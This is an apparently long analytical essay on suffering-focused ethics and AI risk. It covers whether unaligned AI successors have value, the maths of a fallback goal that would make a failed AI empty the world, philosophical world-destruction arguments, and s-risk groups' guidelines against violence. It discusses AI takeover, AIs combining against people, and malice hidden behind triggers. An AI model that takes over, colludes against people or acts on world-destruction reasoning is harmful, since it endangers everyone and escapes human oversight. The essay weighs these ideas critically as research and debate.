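The third column of the table raises the question of which unaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has called this possibly the most important question in moral philosophy at present. He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

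Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would pass this test, but he warns against assuming that most would. In a passage quoted in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he says that people who expect to be happy with whatever AI does tend to compare AIs to children. He thinks comparing them to corporations is equally accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also separates whether an AI deserves kind treatment from whether its plans are good, so people could owe an AI decent treatment and still have good reason not to let it run the universe.

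The reply in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more sympathetic to the automated PepsiCo. An AI with a strange goal could be conscious and enjoy achieving it, much as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. Consciousness may not be rare. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. AIs that learn from human writing will probably also pick up human ideas about what matters, even if they don't adopt human preferences. The post concludes that a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, has no clear reason to prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned one. It finds a much clearer case for alignment on views that prioritize people alive today or the survival of the human species.

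In this argument, most of the value is a by-product of AIs pursuing other things. Deliberate efforts to create good lives might produce far more value. If so, the comparison depends on who would make those efforts, and at least some humans would. An AI that can enjoy success can presumably also suffer from failure, so consciousness alone doesn't make its civilisation good.

The standard for a fallback is much lower than Christiano's. An AI civilisation that scores 0.05 is a terrible successor, but a classical utilitarian would still prefer it to an empty world. Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by building them, though he thought further reflection could move this estimate to zero or above 90%. A fallback that could not distinguish a mediocre AI civilisation from a miserable one would sometimes destroy a civilisation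 worth keeping.

Developers could instead design the fallback to create a good AI civilisation. But the AI would then have to get the welfare of minds right after its main goal had failed, which risks a near miss.

### The cost of a false trigger

A fallback may also trigger when people could still have recovered. Let the empty world score 0 and the future that people could have recovered score 1, so that a false trigger costs 1. Let the dystopia score −D, so that preventing it is worth D. If a share q of all triggers are false, the average gain per trigger is

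(1 − q) × D − q

which is positive only if

q < D / (1 + D)

| Value of preventing the dystopia (D) | Highest acceptable share of false triggers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |

When D is 0.1, the dystopia is only slightly worse than an empty world, and if ten of every hundred triggers were false, they would do more harm than the other ninety did good. When D is 10, ninety false triggers in a hundred would still be acceptable, because the ten correct ones would gain 100 and the false ones would lose 90. The earlier illustration, with a human future worth 0.1 and a failed one worth −0.5, corresponds to a D of 5, so at most 83% of triggers could be false.

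These limits are harder to meet than they look, because the share of false triggers depends on how rare dystopias are as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose 10 in 1,000 failures would lead to a lasting dystopia and people could recover from the other 990. A detector that classifies 90% of each group correctly would catch 9 dystopias and trigger falsely 99 times. About 92% of its triggers would be false, which is too many even when D is 10. Cutting false triggers from 10% of recoverable cases to 1% would lower that share to 52%, which is acceptable if D is above 1.1.

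An empty world might not stay empty. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that other life on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation if only humans died out, and aliens might also settle the space. Let e be the expected value of whatever these newcomers would build, and assume that they would get nothing if either humans or the dystopian AI kept the space. A false trigger then costs 1 − e, a correct one gains D + e, and the limit becomes

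q < (D + e) / (1 + D)

If e is 0.25, the limit rises from 9% to 32% when D is 0.1, but only from 91% to 93% when D is 10. If the newcomers would do slightly more harm than good, with e at −0.05, the limit at D = 0.1 falls below 5%. None of this applies if the AI empties the Earth and then fills space with worthless structures, because the newcomers would have nowhere to settle.

### Waiting before acting

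Extinction is permanent, which seems a good reason for a fallback to wait. People make a similar argument about humanity, that if we survive, we can still decide to stop later. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* objects that the inhabitants of a dystopia are very unlikely to have the power or the will to end it. If they did, the world would probably not be so bad. The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, whose decisions would be worse than ours. It recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, but does not recommend raising the risk of extinction.

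A fallback is an attempt to preserve an option that the inhabitants of a dystopia would lack, by building it in beforehand. Whether it should wait depends on how long it would keep working. Suppose that 40% of triggers are false and that waiting a year would reveal which ones. With D at 1, acting at once gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Waiting gains 0.6 times the probability that the fallback still works a year later, so it is better if that probability is above one third. With D at 10, acting at once gains 5.6 and waiting gains 6 times the same probability, which must now be above 93%. (This ignores the suffering during the year, which would be small compared with a dystopia that lasted millions of years.)

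The people who fear dystopia most are therefore the least willing to accept delay, although they would also lose the most if the fallback stopped working. A commenter on the post about option value adds that keeping options open appeals most to someone who will make the later choice personally. Humanity as a whole might choose something that person would find horrifying, such as severe punishment of outsiders.

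### Who could make this choice?

Gloor identifies two difficulties with backup goals: making them trigger in the right circumstances, and choosing criteria that people with different values could all accept. The calculation above shows that the two are closely connected. Three people might put D at 0.1, 1 and 10. If 30% of a fallback's triggers are false, the first person expects it to do harm, while the other two think it worthwhile. All three can accept it only if fewer than 9% of its triggers are false, and a trigger that strict will probably miss some dystopias that the other two badly want to prevent.

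Some people would reject any such fallback. In the discussion under *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, one commenter claimed that virtually everyone would rather die than suffer indefinitely, and another replied that people differ a great deal on this. Anyone who would prefer a miserable world to an empty one has a negative D, so no error rate, however low, would make the fallback acceptable to them.

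Even if most people agreed on D, it would be unclear who had the right to act on it. A person can refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance, but only for themselves. An AI company that secretly installed such a fallback would be deciding when to kill 8 billion people. A government could speak only for its own citizens. An international agreement after a public debate would have a better claim, but a majority that prefers death to suffering does not obviously gain the right to kill a minority that doesn't. Children and people not yet born couldn't consent to any of these arrangements.

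Asking the survivors what they want may not settle the question. If the AI can ask them and respect their answer, the situation may still be recoverable, and a cruel or deceptive AI could force or fake their consent.

The problem of consent is smallest when no people are left alive. A false trigger also does the least harm then, because there is no human recovery to cut short. These are both reasons to restrict any fallback that empties the world to cases in which humanity is already gone. The AI would still have to consider any artificial minds it had created, some of which might want to go on living.

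Ordering an AI to destroy everything under certain conditions also creates a security problem, because anyone who can fake those conditions can use the AI as a weapon, or extort others by threatening to.

### Goals that involve no minds

Instead of a fallback that aims at destruction, developers could give the AI a goal that has nothing to do with minds, such as proving theorems on a fixed set of computers. This might also avoid a dystopia, and a false trigger could do much less harm because people might survive it. If the harm from a false trigger is c instead of 1, the limit becomes D/(c + D). The table uses invented values for this harm and assumes that each fallback would prevent the whole dystopia.

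| D | Destruction (c = 1) | Goal without minds (c = 0.5) | Stopping (c = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 17% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 99% |
| 10 | 91% | 95% | 99.9% |

When stopping is enough to end the danger, the AI can reasonably stop at the slightest sign of trouble, and people who disagree widely about D can accept the same sensitive trigger. A goal without minds has a smaller advantage over destruction, and none if it prevents only half of the dystopia's harm.

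It has other advantages that the table leaves out. An AI ordered to eliminate minds would need a description of minds and a reason to search for them. If a bug reversed that order, the AI might try to create as many minds as possible, whereas a reversed goal about theorems would still have nothing to do with minds. People who believe in rights would also more easily accept a fallback that never instructs the AI to kill anyone, although they could still object if its designers knew the AI would kill people anyway.

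Redwood Research expects that an all-powerful AI with no motive to spare people would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. An ambitious goal that involves no minds, such as proving as many theorems as possible, could therefore be as deadly as an order to destroy. A modest goal might avoid the expansion but, as with Gloor's paperclip protector, leave the AI with vast resources for side projects that involve suffering minds. Developers would have to limit the computers and energy the AI may use for any purpose, as well as its goal. An AI that kept to that resource limit would behave much like one that had shut down.

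## Does giving priority to suffering imply destroying the world?

A fallback that empties the world makes sense, if ever, only when no good future is still possible. But critics of suffering-focused ethics suspect that it implies everyone should die even if the future would be good. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s. The objection is usually aimed at negative utilitarianism, the view that one should minimise total suffering and that happiness cannot make up for it.

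### The ruler with the weapon

The philosopher Karl Popper had proposed that, instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number, people should demand "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". In reply, R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all humans instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. The argument can be set out in five steps:

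1. An act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to less suffering.
2. Killing everyone painlessly would lead to less suffering than any alternative.
3. So the ruler ought to kill everyone.
4. But killing everyone would be wicked.
5. So the principle in step 1 is false.

The reasoning is valid, so a defender has to deny step 2 or step 4, or hold a view other than the one in step 1.

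Smart made the same argument about individual murders. On this principle, a painless killing benefits the victim, and even a stabbing could be justified, since a knife in the back hurts only briefly compared with a lifetime of toothache and illness. He admitted that Popper had two further principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, which a "benevolent world-exploder" might violate. But he thought the case against tyranny rested on the misery it causes in the long run, which destroying the world would not cause.

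Popper was probably never a negative utilitarian. According to Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper accepted that Smart's conclusion would follow if the principle were a test of right action, but said he had meant it as a rule of thumb for public policy. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* disputes part of this, because Popper also called the fight against suffering a duty, but it agrees that he was not a utilitarian.

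Step 2 is false for some versions of the weapon. If only humans died, wild animals might take over the land and suffer there in greater numbers. Even if all sentient life died, it might evolve again. *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026) reviews several replies of this kind, including David Pearce's point that nobody could plan such a killing without causing great distress. Harry Acton and John Watkins objected that reducing suffering is different from eliminating it. J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, answered that this was like denying that zero is a number.

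Tabatabaei objects that most of these replies concern practical obstacles. This seems right, because a thought experiment can include a weapon that works in secret, kills every sentient being and prevents life from returning. Tabatabaei also cites mass suicides such as Jonestown to show that people who want to escape suffering can slide into destruction. But those groups weren't following negative utilitarianism, and how people might misuse a theory is a different question from what it implies.

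### The replacement argument

Smart thought that traditional utilitarianism "does better", because it counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem in another form. It adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, regardless of whose they are. It therefore implies that if someone could kill everyone painlessly and replace them with happier beings, doing so would be right.

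This argument predates Knutsson, who quotes Dale Jamieson writing in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of it. In Jamieson's version, the replacements are exactly as happy as the people they replace, so a utilitarian has no objection to the killing. If the replacements are slightly happier, and nothing better is available, the killing becomes a duty.

The figures below are invented. Traditional utilitarians rank the options by the last column, while negative utilitarians look only at suffering.

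| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone and leave nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and replace them | 200 | 70 | 130 |

Both theories recommend killing everyone, but traditional utilitarianism does so to replace them, while negative utilitarianism does so to leave no one. If killing everyone without replacing them were impossible, the traditional utilitarian would still have to kill, but the negative utilitarian would not, because replacement raises suffering from 40 to 70.

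The parallel also holds for perfect worlds. A negative utilitarian should painlessly destroy a paradise to prevent one mild, brief pain, and a traditional utilitarian should destroy a paradise with no pain in it if its replacement would be slightly happier. Traditional utilitarianism also recommends destroying the world without replacing it when the future would contain more suffering than happiness.

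Utilitarians have standard replies to smaller cases of this type, such as the doctor who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Knutsson asks whether any of these replies works better for traditional utilitarianism than for negative utilitarianism.

- **The killing would not be so terrible.** A traditional utilitarian can describe how wonderful the replacements would be. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who has written favourably about replacing humanity, though not about killing it, imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. A negative utilitarian can describe future torture instead, or point to how badly most animals live now. Two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10 gave caged hens −8 and −7, though they split over chickens raised for meat, at 3 and −8. Knutsson adds that the killings people find easiest to accept, such as putting down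 an injured animal or shooting an attacker, prevent something bad. Few people accept killing in order to create more happiness.
- **It would never be the best option in practice.** Both kinds of utilitarian have strong reasons to cooperate with people who want to live, and both would face great uncertainty about what came afterwards. Knutsson considers the two situations roughly equally likely to arise, but says he hasn't settled the matter.
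- **Good utilitarians would not think this way.** They might do more good by developing a character that makes killing unthinkable. But the killing would still be right by their own standard if it had the best results, and a negative utilitarian could develop the same character.

Knutsson concludes that the world-destruction argument gives no one a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. He expects the same to hold for prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. His conclusion is only comparative, so someone who rejects both forms of utilitarianism because they permit mass killing can still accept it.

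### Does it matter that replacement leaves a good world behind?

A traditional utilitarian can answer that replacement leaves a flourishing world, while Smart's explosion leaves nothing. Ord relies on a similar thought when he says that most people support humanity's survival because they see some positive value in it.

Whether the answer succeeds depends on why the ruler's act was wrong. If it was wrong because it killed billions of people who wanted to live, replacement is no better, because it kills the same people and the happiness of strangers who come later doesn't compensate them. Replacement does avoid the problem if the act was wrong because it left the universe empty.

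In some other cases, only one of these two objections applies. Suppose everyone freely decided to have no children, and humanity died out peacefully. Nobody would be killed, but the world would lose all future human happiness. Now suppose someone killed the inhabitants of a perfect world to make room for a marginally happier population. No happiness would be lost overall, yet the act seems about as wicked as the ruler's. So the killing must account for at least a large part of the horror in Smart's example, and to that extent Knutsson's parallel holds.

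But the parallel doesn't answer the objection about emptiness. Knutsson sets aside the complaint that negative utilitarianism gives happiness too little weight, and treats the world-destruction argument as one about violence. A critic who cares mainly about the lost future can therefore accept everything he says about replacement and still prefer the traditional theory. Knutsson's response to that critic is that positive well-being doesn't exist. He says that even at the high points of his life he has noticed mainly relief. Many people would describe their experience differently, and he admits he is unsure what more can be said to them.

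### Ord's objections and the answers to them

Ord argues that negative utilitarianism fails even without the exploding world. He divides it into four versions and attacks each.

| Version | What it holds | Ord's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | It would not matter if a utopia lost nearly all its joy |
| Lexical | Happiness counts, but no amount outweighs any suffering | One pinprick would justify giving up that joy |
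| Lexical threshold | No amount of happiness outweighs some suffering | A tiny increase in pain must somewhere make it infinitely worse |
| Weak | Suffering counts for more, at some exchange rate | Some trades would be wrong even though they benefit everyone |

The Center for Reducing Suffering answers the first two objections by changing the starting point. Ord describes people who already have great joy and then lose it, which sounds like harm. If no world existed yet, it would be less obviously a mistake to create people who were never troubled by anything instead of blissful people. This weakens Ord's charge of callousness, but many people will still have the intuition that the blissful world is better.

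Ord objects to threshold views with a chain of small steps. Suppose fifty steps lead from agony down to a pinprick, and each pain is at least half as bad as the one before it. The agony is then at most about a quadrillion times as bad as the pinprick. That number is huge but finite, so if some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough happiness should be able to outweigh the agony.

Knutsson (2016) gives two replies. The first is that the line between the two kinds of suffering may be vague, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a person stops being bald. The second is that the value of happiness may have a ceiling. If all possible happiness is worth at most 1 million units, it can outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but not 2 million.

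The second reply blocks Ord's conclusion but has two problems. If suffering has no ceiling, 2 million units of it could consist entirely of pinpricks, so the view would no longer give special importance to agony. The view would also count against any very large future, because suffering would keep adding up after happiness had reached its limit.

Ord considers his last objection the most serious. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily scores this as 10 − 50 = −40 and must oppose it, even though the units measure what each person gains and loses. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that suffering may simply reduce a person's well-being more than equally intense happiness increases it. On that measure, the trade isn't in anyone's interest. This reply makes the weak version coherent but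 brings it closer to traditional utilitarianism, since the two would then differ mainly over how much harm a given pain does.

Knutsson also rejects Ord's claim that, as far as Ord knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported the theory. He cites, among others, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who placed themselves in the "negative utilitarian family". Both have endorsed the world-destruction argument against the strong version, so someone can clearly give suffering extra weight and still be horrified by Smart's ruler.

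### Better is not the same as permissible

Step 1 of Smart's argument makes results the only test of a right act. This connects a claim about the value of outcomes, that an empty world would be better, to a claim about what people are allowed to do, that someone may empty the world. Without that step, a person can believe both that it would have been better if life had never evolved and that it is always wrong to kill people who want to live.

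In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding add that even the first claim doesn't follow automatically from the belief that nothing is positively good. Being killed might itself be bad for the victims, or acts of destruction might be bad in themselves. The best outcome could then be for people to end suffering peacefully and by consent.

The main suffering-focused views differ on both claims:

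| View | Is an empty world better than ours? | May the ruler use the weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong negative utilitarianism | Yes, if suffering never returns | Yes, it is a duty |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | Only if weighted suffering exceeds happiness | Only if it has the best result |
| Threshold view that judges acts by results | Yes, if anyone will suffer badly enough | Only if it has the best result |
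| Priority to suffering, plus an absolute right not to be killed | Possibly | No |
| Häyry's need-based view | Perhaps, but that doesn't settle what to do | No |

**Rights and side constraints** offer the clearest way to avoid this implication. A side constraint limits what people may do, even for the sake of a better result. Someone can hold that reducing suffering is the most important aim and still rule out killing to achieve it. R. N. Smart thought that anyone who took the aim seriously would override the other principles, but that assumes those principles matter only as ways to reduce suffering.

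Whether the constraint forbids destroying the world depends on its wording. Knutsson and Vinding describe a rule from Ragnar Ohlsson that forbids benefiting people with acceptable lives if someone else would die or suffer unbearably as a result. This rules out replacement, where the beneficiaries are happy newcomers. It doesn't clearly rule out using Smart's weapon, since the user could claim to be sparing people whose lives would be unbearable. A right that gives way when enough is at stake may also fail to rule it out, since no stakes could be larger than all future suffering. To reliably forbid the ruler from using the weapon, the right has to be close to absolute, and then it also forbids killing one person to save millions from torture.

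**Views that count happiness** imply destroying the world unless there is enough happiness to outweigh the suffering. In the replacement example, leaving everyone alive gives 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, so it beats an empty world as long as suffering counts less than 2.5 times as heavily as happiness. But these views also face the replacement argument. With those figures, leaving everyone alive is never the best of the three options, whatever weight suffering has. Replacement is best when the weight is low, and destruction is best when it is high.

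Most people prefer to live, but counting thwarted preferences as bad isn't enough to stop the view from implying that the world should be destroyed. Everyone born later will also die, many of them unwillingly. If the aim is to minimise the number of thwarted wishes to live, killing 8 billion people now could prevent a larger number of unwanted deaths in the future. Counting death as a harm protects people only if the view also forbids killing some people to prevent more deaths.

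**Threshold views** are the most vulnerable to this objection among views that allow happiness to count. If one sufficiently terrible life outweighs any number of good ones, a large future is almost certain to contain such a life and so be worse than no future. A supporter can set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it, but the view then barely applies to the suffering that actually occurs. Otherwise, the supporter needs a separate rule against killing.

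### Häyry's two needs

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to repair negative utilitarianism by replacing suffering with the frustration of two basic needs, which he treats as equally important: the need not to suffer and the need to run one's own life. When meeting one person's needs would frustrate another's, he defers the case to a wider ethical inquiry instead of adding up the totals.

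In Häyry's version of Smart's example, someone could make humanity vanish instantly by pushing a Big Red Button. Häyry argues that this person has no duty to push it, because humanity can autonomously accept the suffering that comes with continuing to exist. In his view, people who disagree may end their own lives but nobody else's. If everyone freely agreed to let the species die out, he would consider that rational but not a duty. He extends some of this protection to animals, which generally behave as if they want to survive.

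This gives the right answer about the button, but the second need contributes less to that answer than it seems to. Frustrated autonomy could also be minimised, and future people will experience plenty of it. The protection comes from refusing to trade one person's needs against another's, which Häyry openly calls a side constraint.

He also treats future people unevenly. When he discusses having children, their future frustration counts against creating them, and the conflict is serious enough that he defers the case. When he discusses the button, only the choice of the people alive now seems to matter. If future people counted there as well, he would have to defer that case too, and answer "not without further inquiry" instead of a plain no.

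### Mogensen's argument about the weight of suffering

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) shows that a threshold view follows from assumptions many people accept without any special concern for suffering, which makes the view harder to reject than it may seem. On this view, some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives come with it.

Two of his premises concern lives that are bad to different degrees:

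- **Agony is worse than any amount of mild misery.** Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
- **Good lives can always be outweighed.** For any group of good lives, there is some number of bad lives, even mildly bad ones, that would make it worse to add both groups than to add neither.

He also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

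The proof starts by supposing that one tortured life is no worse than 1,000 mildly bad ones. Adding up 10 billion such comparisons, 10 billion tortured lives would be no worse than 10 trillion mildly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives.

By the second premise, any group of good lives would be outweighed by some number of mildly bad lives, perhaps a trillion. One tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives together, so it outweighs the good lives too.

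Mogensen doesn't recommend accepting this result. He thinks its biggest drawback is that it appears to make extinction desirable, since some future person will almost certainly have a life that bad. But every way of avoiding the result also has drawbacks.

Mogensen can't take seriously the option of giving up transitivity. If unaffected people mattered, the value of having a child today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Denying that all populations can be compared is more plausible, but it only weakens the conclusion by raising the number of tortured lives needed to outweigh everything else. Even if that number were ten billion, it would be one in a billion billion of the 10^28 expected future people in an estimate he cites.

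Traditional utilitarians reject the first premise, so they must accept that ten billion people in constant agony would be better than a large enough population whose lives fall just short of being worth living. If each life of agony scored −1,000 and each of the others −0.01, more than a quadrillion of the milder lives would be worse. Philosophers call this implication the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and many find it very hard to believe.

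The remaining option is to reject the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of mildly bad ones can outweigh them. This choice already matters for how we judge farming. American farms produced almost 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. If those chickens' lives were slightly worse than no life at all, the second premise implies that enough such lives would outweigh the best human ones. Rejecting the premise lets an optimist deny this, but it also means that creating a few superb lives could justify creating any number of slightly miserable ones.

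The threshold view's rivals also have implications that are hard to accept, so it is hard to dismiss the view merely because it seems to favour extinction. Mogensen's conclusion is about which populations are better, not what anyone may do. He notes that people may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on adding up the value of lives. Someone could therefore accept his whole proof and still consistently hold that Smart's ruler must not use the weapon.

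## Could work against extreme suffering raise the risk of extinction?

Work against extreme suffering could raise extinction risk as a side effect of one of its measures, or because an organisation knowingly accepted more extinction risk in return for less suffering. The ideas behind this work might also lead someone to attack humanity without anyone else's support, though believing that an empty world would be better than ours doesn't by itself raise the risk.

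### Unintended side effects

The side effects already mentioned are all plausible, including loopholes in rules about surrogate goals, AIs combining against people and developers taking more risks. But nobody has measured how much any of them would change the risk of extinction.

Even a small side effect can lead people to disagree about whether a measure is worthwhile. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of an s-risk outcome by half a percentage point but raises the chance of extinction by two points. It does good overall only if the s-risk outcome is more than four times as great a loss as extinction. In the earlier illustration, a human future was worth 0.1, an empty one 0 and a terrible one −0.5. Compared with the human future, the terrible one is a loss of 0.6 and extinction a loss of 0.1, so the measure is worthwhile. Someone who values the human future at 0.5 would put the losses at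 1 and 0.5, and would reject the measure. If it raised the chance of extinction by only a tenth of a point, it would be worthwhile under either set of values.

### When preventing extinction adds suffering

Preventing extinction can also raise the risk of extreme suffering, because people have to survive to cause suffering on a vast scale. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and humanity has a 2% chance of ending up in an s-risk outcome if it survives. Removing the extinction risk would raise the overall chance of an s-risk outcome from 1.8% to 2%. But 9.8 of the 10 percentage points saved from extinction would go to other futures. If extinction is worth zero, preventing it does net harm only if the s-risk outcome is more than 49 times as bad as those other futures are good. If the chance of an s-risk outcome after survival were 20% instead of 2%, that ratio would drop to 4.

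The calculation assumes that extinction leaves no suffering behind. That may be true of a pandemic, apart from the suffering of wild animals, but it is a poor assumption for an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover could therefore lower s-risk too.

| Measure | Likely effect on extinction risk | Likely effect on s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic shelters | Lower | Slightly higher, because people survive in more futures |
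| Alignment research | Lower | Lower, unless it produces near misses |
| Preventing war between great powers | Lower | Probably lower |
| Training AIs not to be malicious | Unchanged or lower | Lower |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Roughly unchanged | Lower, unless AIs demand more because of them |
| A fallback that empties the world | Higher | Lower if it triggers correctly |

These are judgements about whether each measure raises or lowers each risk, and some could be wrong. If they are roughly right, most of the measures do not require choosing which of the two risks to reduce. Someone worried about both can start with alignment, peace between great powers and training against malice.

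### Looking for backfire in advance

Attempts to reduce s-risks could do great harm as well as great good. An essay listed in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) is titled "S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed". The Center on Long-Term Risk has developed a way to look for the harmful cases before it acts.

DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, a memo published in November 2025, calls an intervention robust to the extent that the case for it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. Those factors include ways of backfiring that nobody has thought of yet. The memo, which credits the framework to Anni Leskelä, divides robustness into two parts:

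- **Outcome robustness.** Changing the thing that the intervention targets, in the intended direction, would do good.
- **Implementation robustness.** The intervention really would change its target in that direction, and it wouldn't change anything else in a way that might outweigh the benefit.

Inoculation prompting shows why both parts matter. It targets the number of malicious AIs, which almost everyone would like to reduce, so its outcome looks robust. But the method might leave malice that a hidden trigger can activate, and so miss its target. It might also work but make a model look so safe that the developer releases it too early.

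DiGiovanni gives examples of both kinds of failure. Two are failures of implementation. AI safety work might make AI companies complacent and so increase the risk that AI disempowers people. It might also make extinction from another cause more likely, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. DiGiovanni's example of an uncertain outcome is that it is unclear whether space colonisation by humans would be better than colonisation by misaligned AI, which is close to the question Tomasik left open. That doubt weakens the case for allowing an AI takeover as much as the case for preventing one.

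The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this line of research "strategic readiness". Its plans for 2025 included working through scenarios and modelling the effects of interventions, to find the conditions in which it should act. By the end of that year, according to its annual review, it had tools for judging whether its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) would reduce s-risks or make things worse. It had also studied when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them. For 2026 it planned to work out when it could safely put both kinds of work into practice, and which events would signal that it was time to do so.

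Much of this research is not public, so outsiders can't tell how strict the screening is or whether it has ever stopped a project. The review describes the tools as a check on s-risks, so a project could pass and still make extinction more likely, unless the center also applies the broader test in DiGiovanni's memo, which counts every effect on the value of the future.

### Accepting more of one risk to reduce the other

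An organisation that spends its money on reducing s-risks instead of extinction risk does not change extinction risk. It would raise the risk only if it backed something that made extinction more likely, or tried to stop others from preventing extinction. The best evidence on whether suffering-focused organisations want to do either is what they have told their own supporters.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In 2019 four people from the foundation and its research institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote communication guidelines for others who shared their concern about suffering. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) said they would not tolerate violent aggression in the name of reducing suffering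 and would act against it. They wanted to avoid even inadvertently encouraging anyone to cause extinction or disrupt efforts to prevent it.

They argued that violence and sabotage violate people's rights, and that extinction would be a disaster by the standards of most other people, including most effective altruists. They also thought an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and could well increase suffering. It would also destroy trust in their community, which would then lose donors, recruits and access to research on AI alignment. They wrote that any future work would be impossible if the community became widely despised.

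They also expected large gains from cooperation. Suppose, for example, that a suffering-focused group can choose between a project that is worth 10 units to it but sets an extinction-focused group back by 8, and one that is worth 8 units to it and does the other group no harm. If the extinction-focused group faces the same kind of choice and both groups choose the second project, each gives up 2 units but avoids a loss of 8, so each ends up 6 units better off.

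Moral uncertainty supports the same conclusion. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a moral view on which an act would do 1 unit of good, and 10% confident in a view on which it would do 20 units of harm. The act's expected value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so they should not do it, even though they think it is probably right. Philosophers disagree about whether we can compare units across moral views like this, but anyone who takes their own fallibility seriously needs some way to give the other view weight.

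Most of these reasons concern consequences and might no longer apply if the consequences changed, but Vollmer and colleagues also called severe violence of this kind unacceptable however good the argument for it. They wrote that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive, and that these researchers work on s-risks because they give suffering extra weight or because so few others do the work.

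### The guidelines of 2019

Vollmer and colleagues worried most about people who combine three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should always maximise expected value by one's own lights even if nearly everyone objects, and that one should act on one's ideas literally and inventively. They already argued against acting alone, and they considered taking ideas seriously to be central to effective altruism. That left pessimism about the future as the belief they could do more to avoid spreading. They asked writers to:

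- discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks, preferably without saying how the future could be bad overall
- include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views
- promote cooperation and compromise with people who have other values
- put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, since these can provoke rash decisions

Before publishing, writers were to consider whether their least sophisticated reader might conclude that it was right to raise the risk of extinction. They could also circulate sensitive drafts privately. They were to put honesty ahead of cooperation if the two conflicted.

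Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a matching document for people focused on extinction, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019). He asked them to acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives, to say when an argument assumes that future lives will be good on average, and to mention ways to prevent astronomical harms where this seemed useful. Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, MacAskill, Ord and others endorsed the document, which took the same position against violence in almost the same words.

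That year Open Philanthropy also recommended granting EAF $1 million over two years. It said it had felt ambivalent about the foundation's work because speculative work on suffering could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share.

Knutsson, who has defended negative utilitarianism against the charge that it uniquely implies destroying the world, saw this as suppression of ideas. He wrote that, judging from a conversation, the foundation might not have received the grant without its guidelines. He asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the guidelines a condition of the grant. By his account, it replied that it had nothing to add to its grant page.

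In *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, the foundation said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. This links the grant to the guidelines but doesn't show that one was a condition of the other. The foundation also admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

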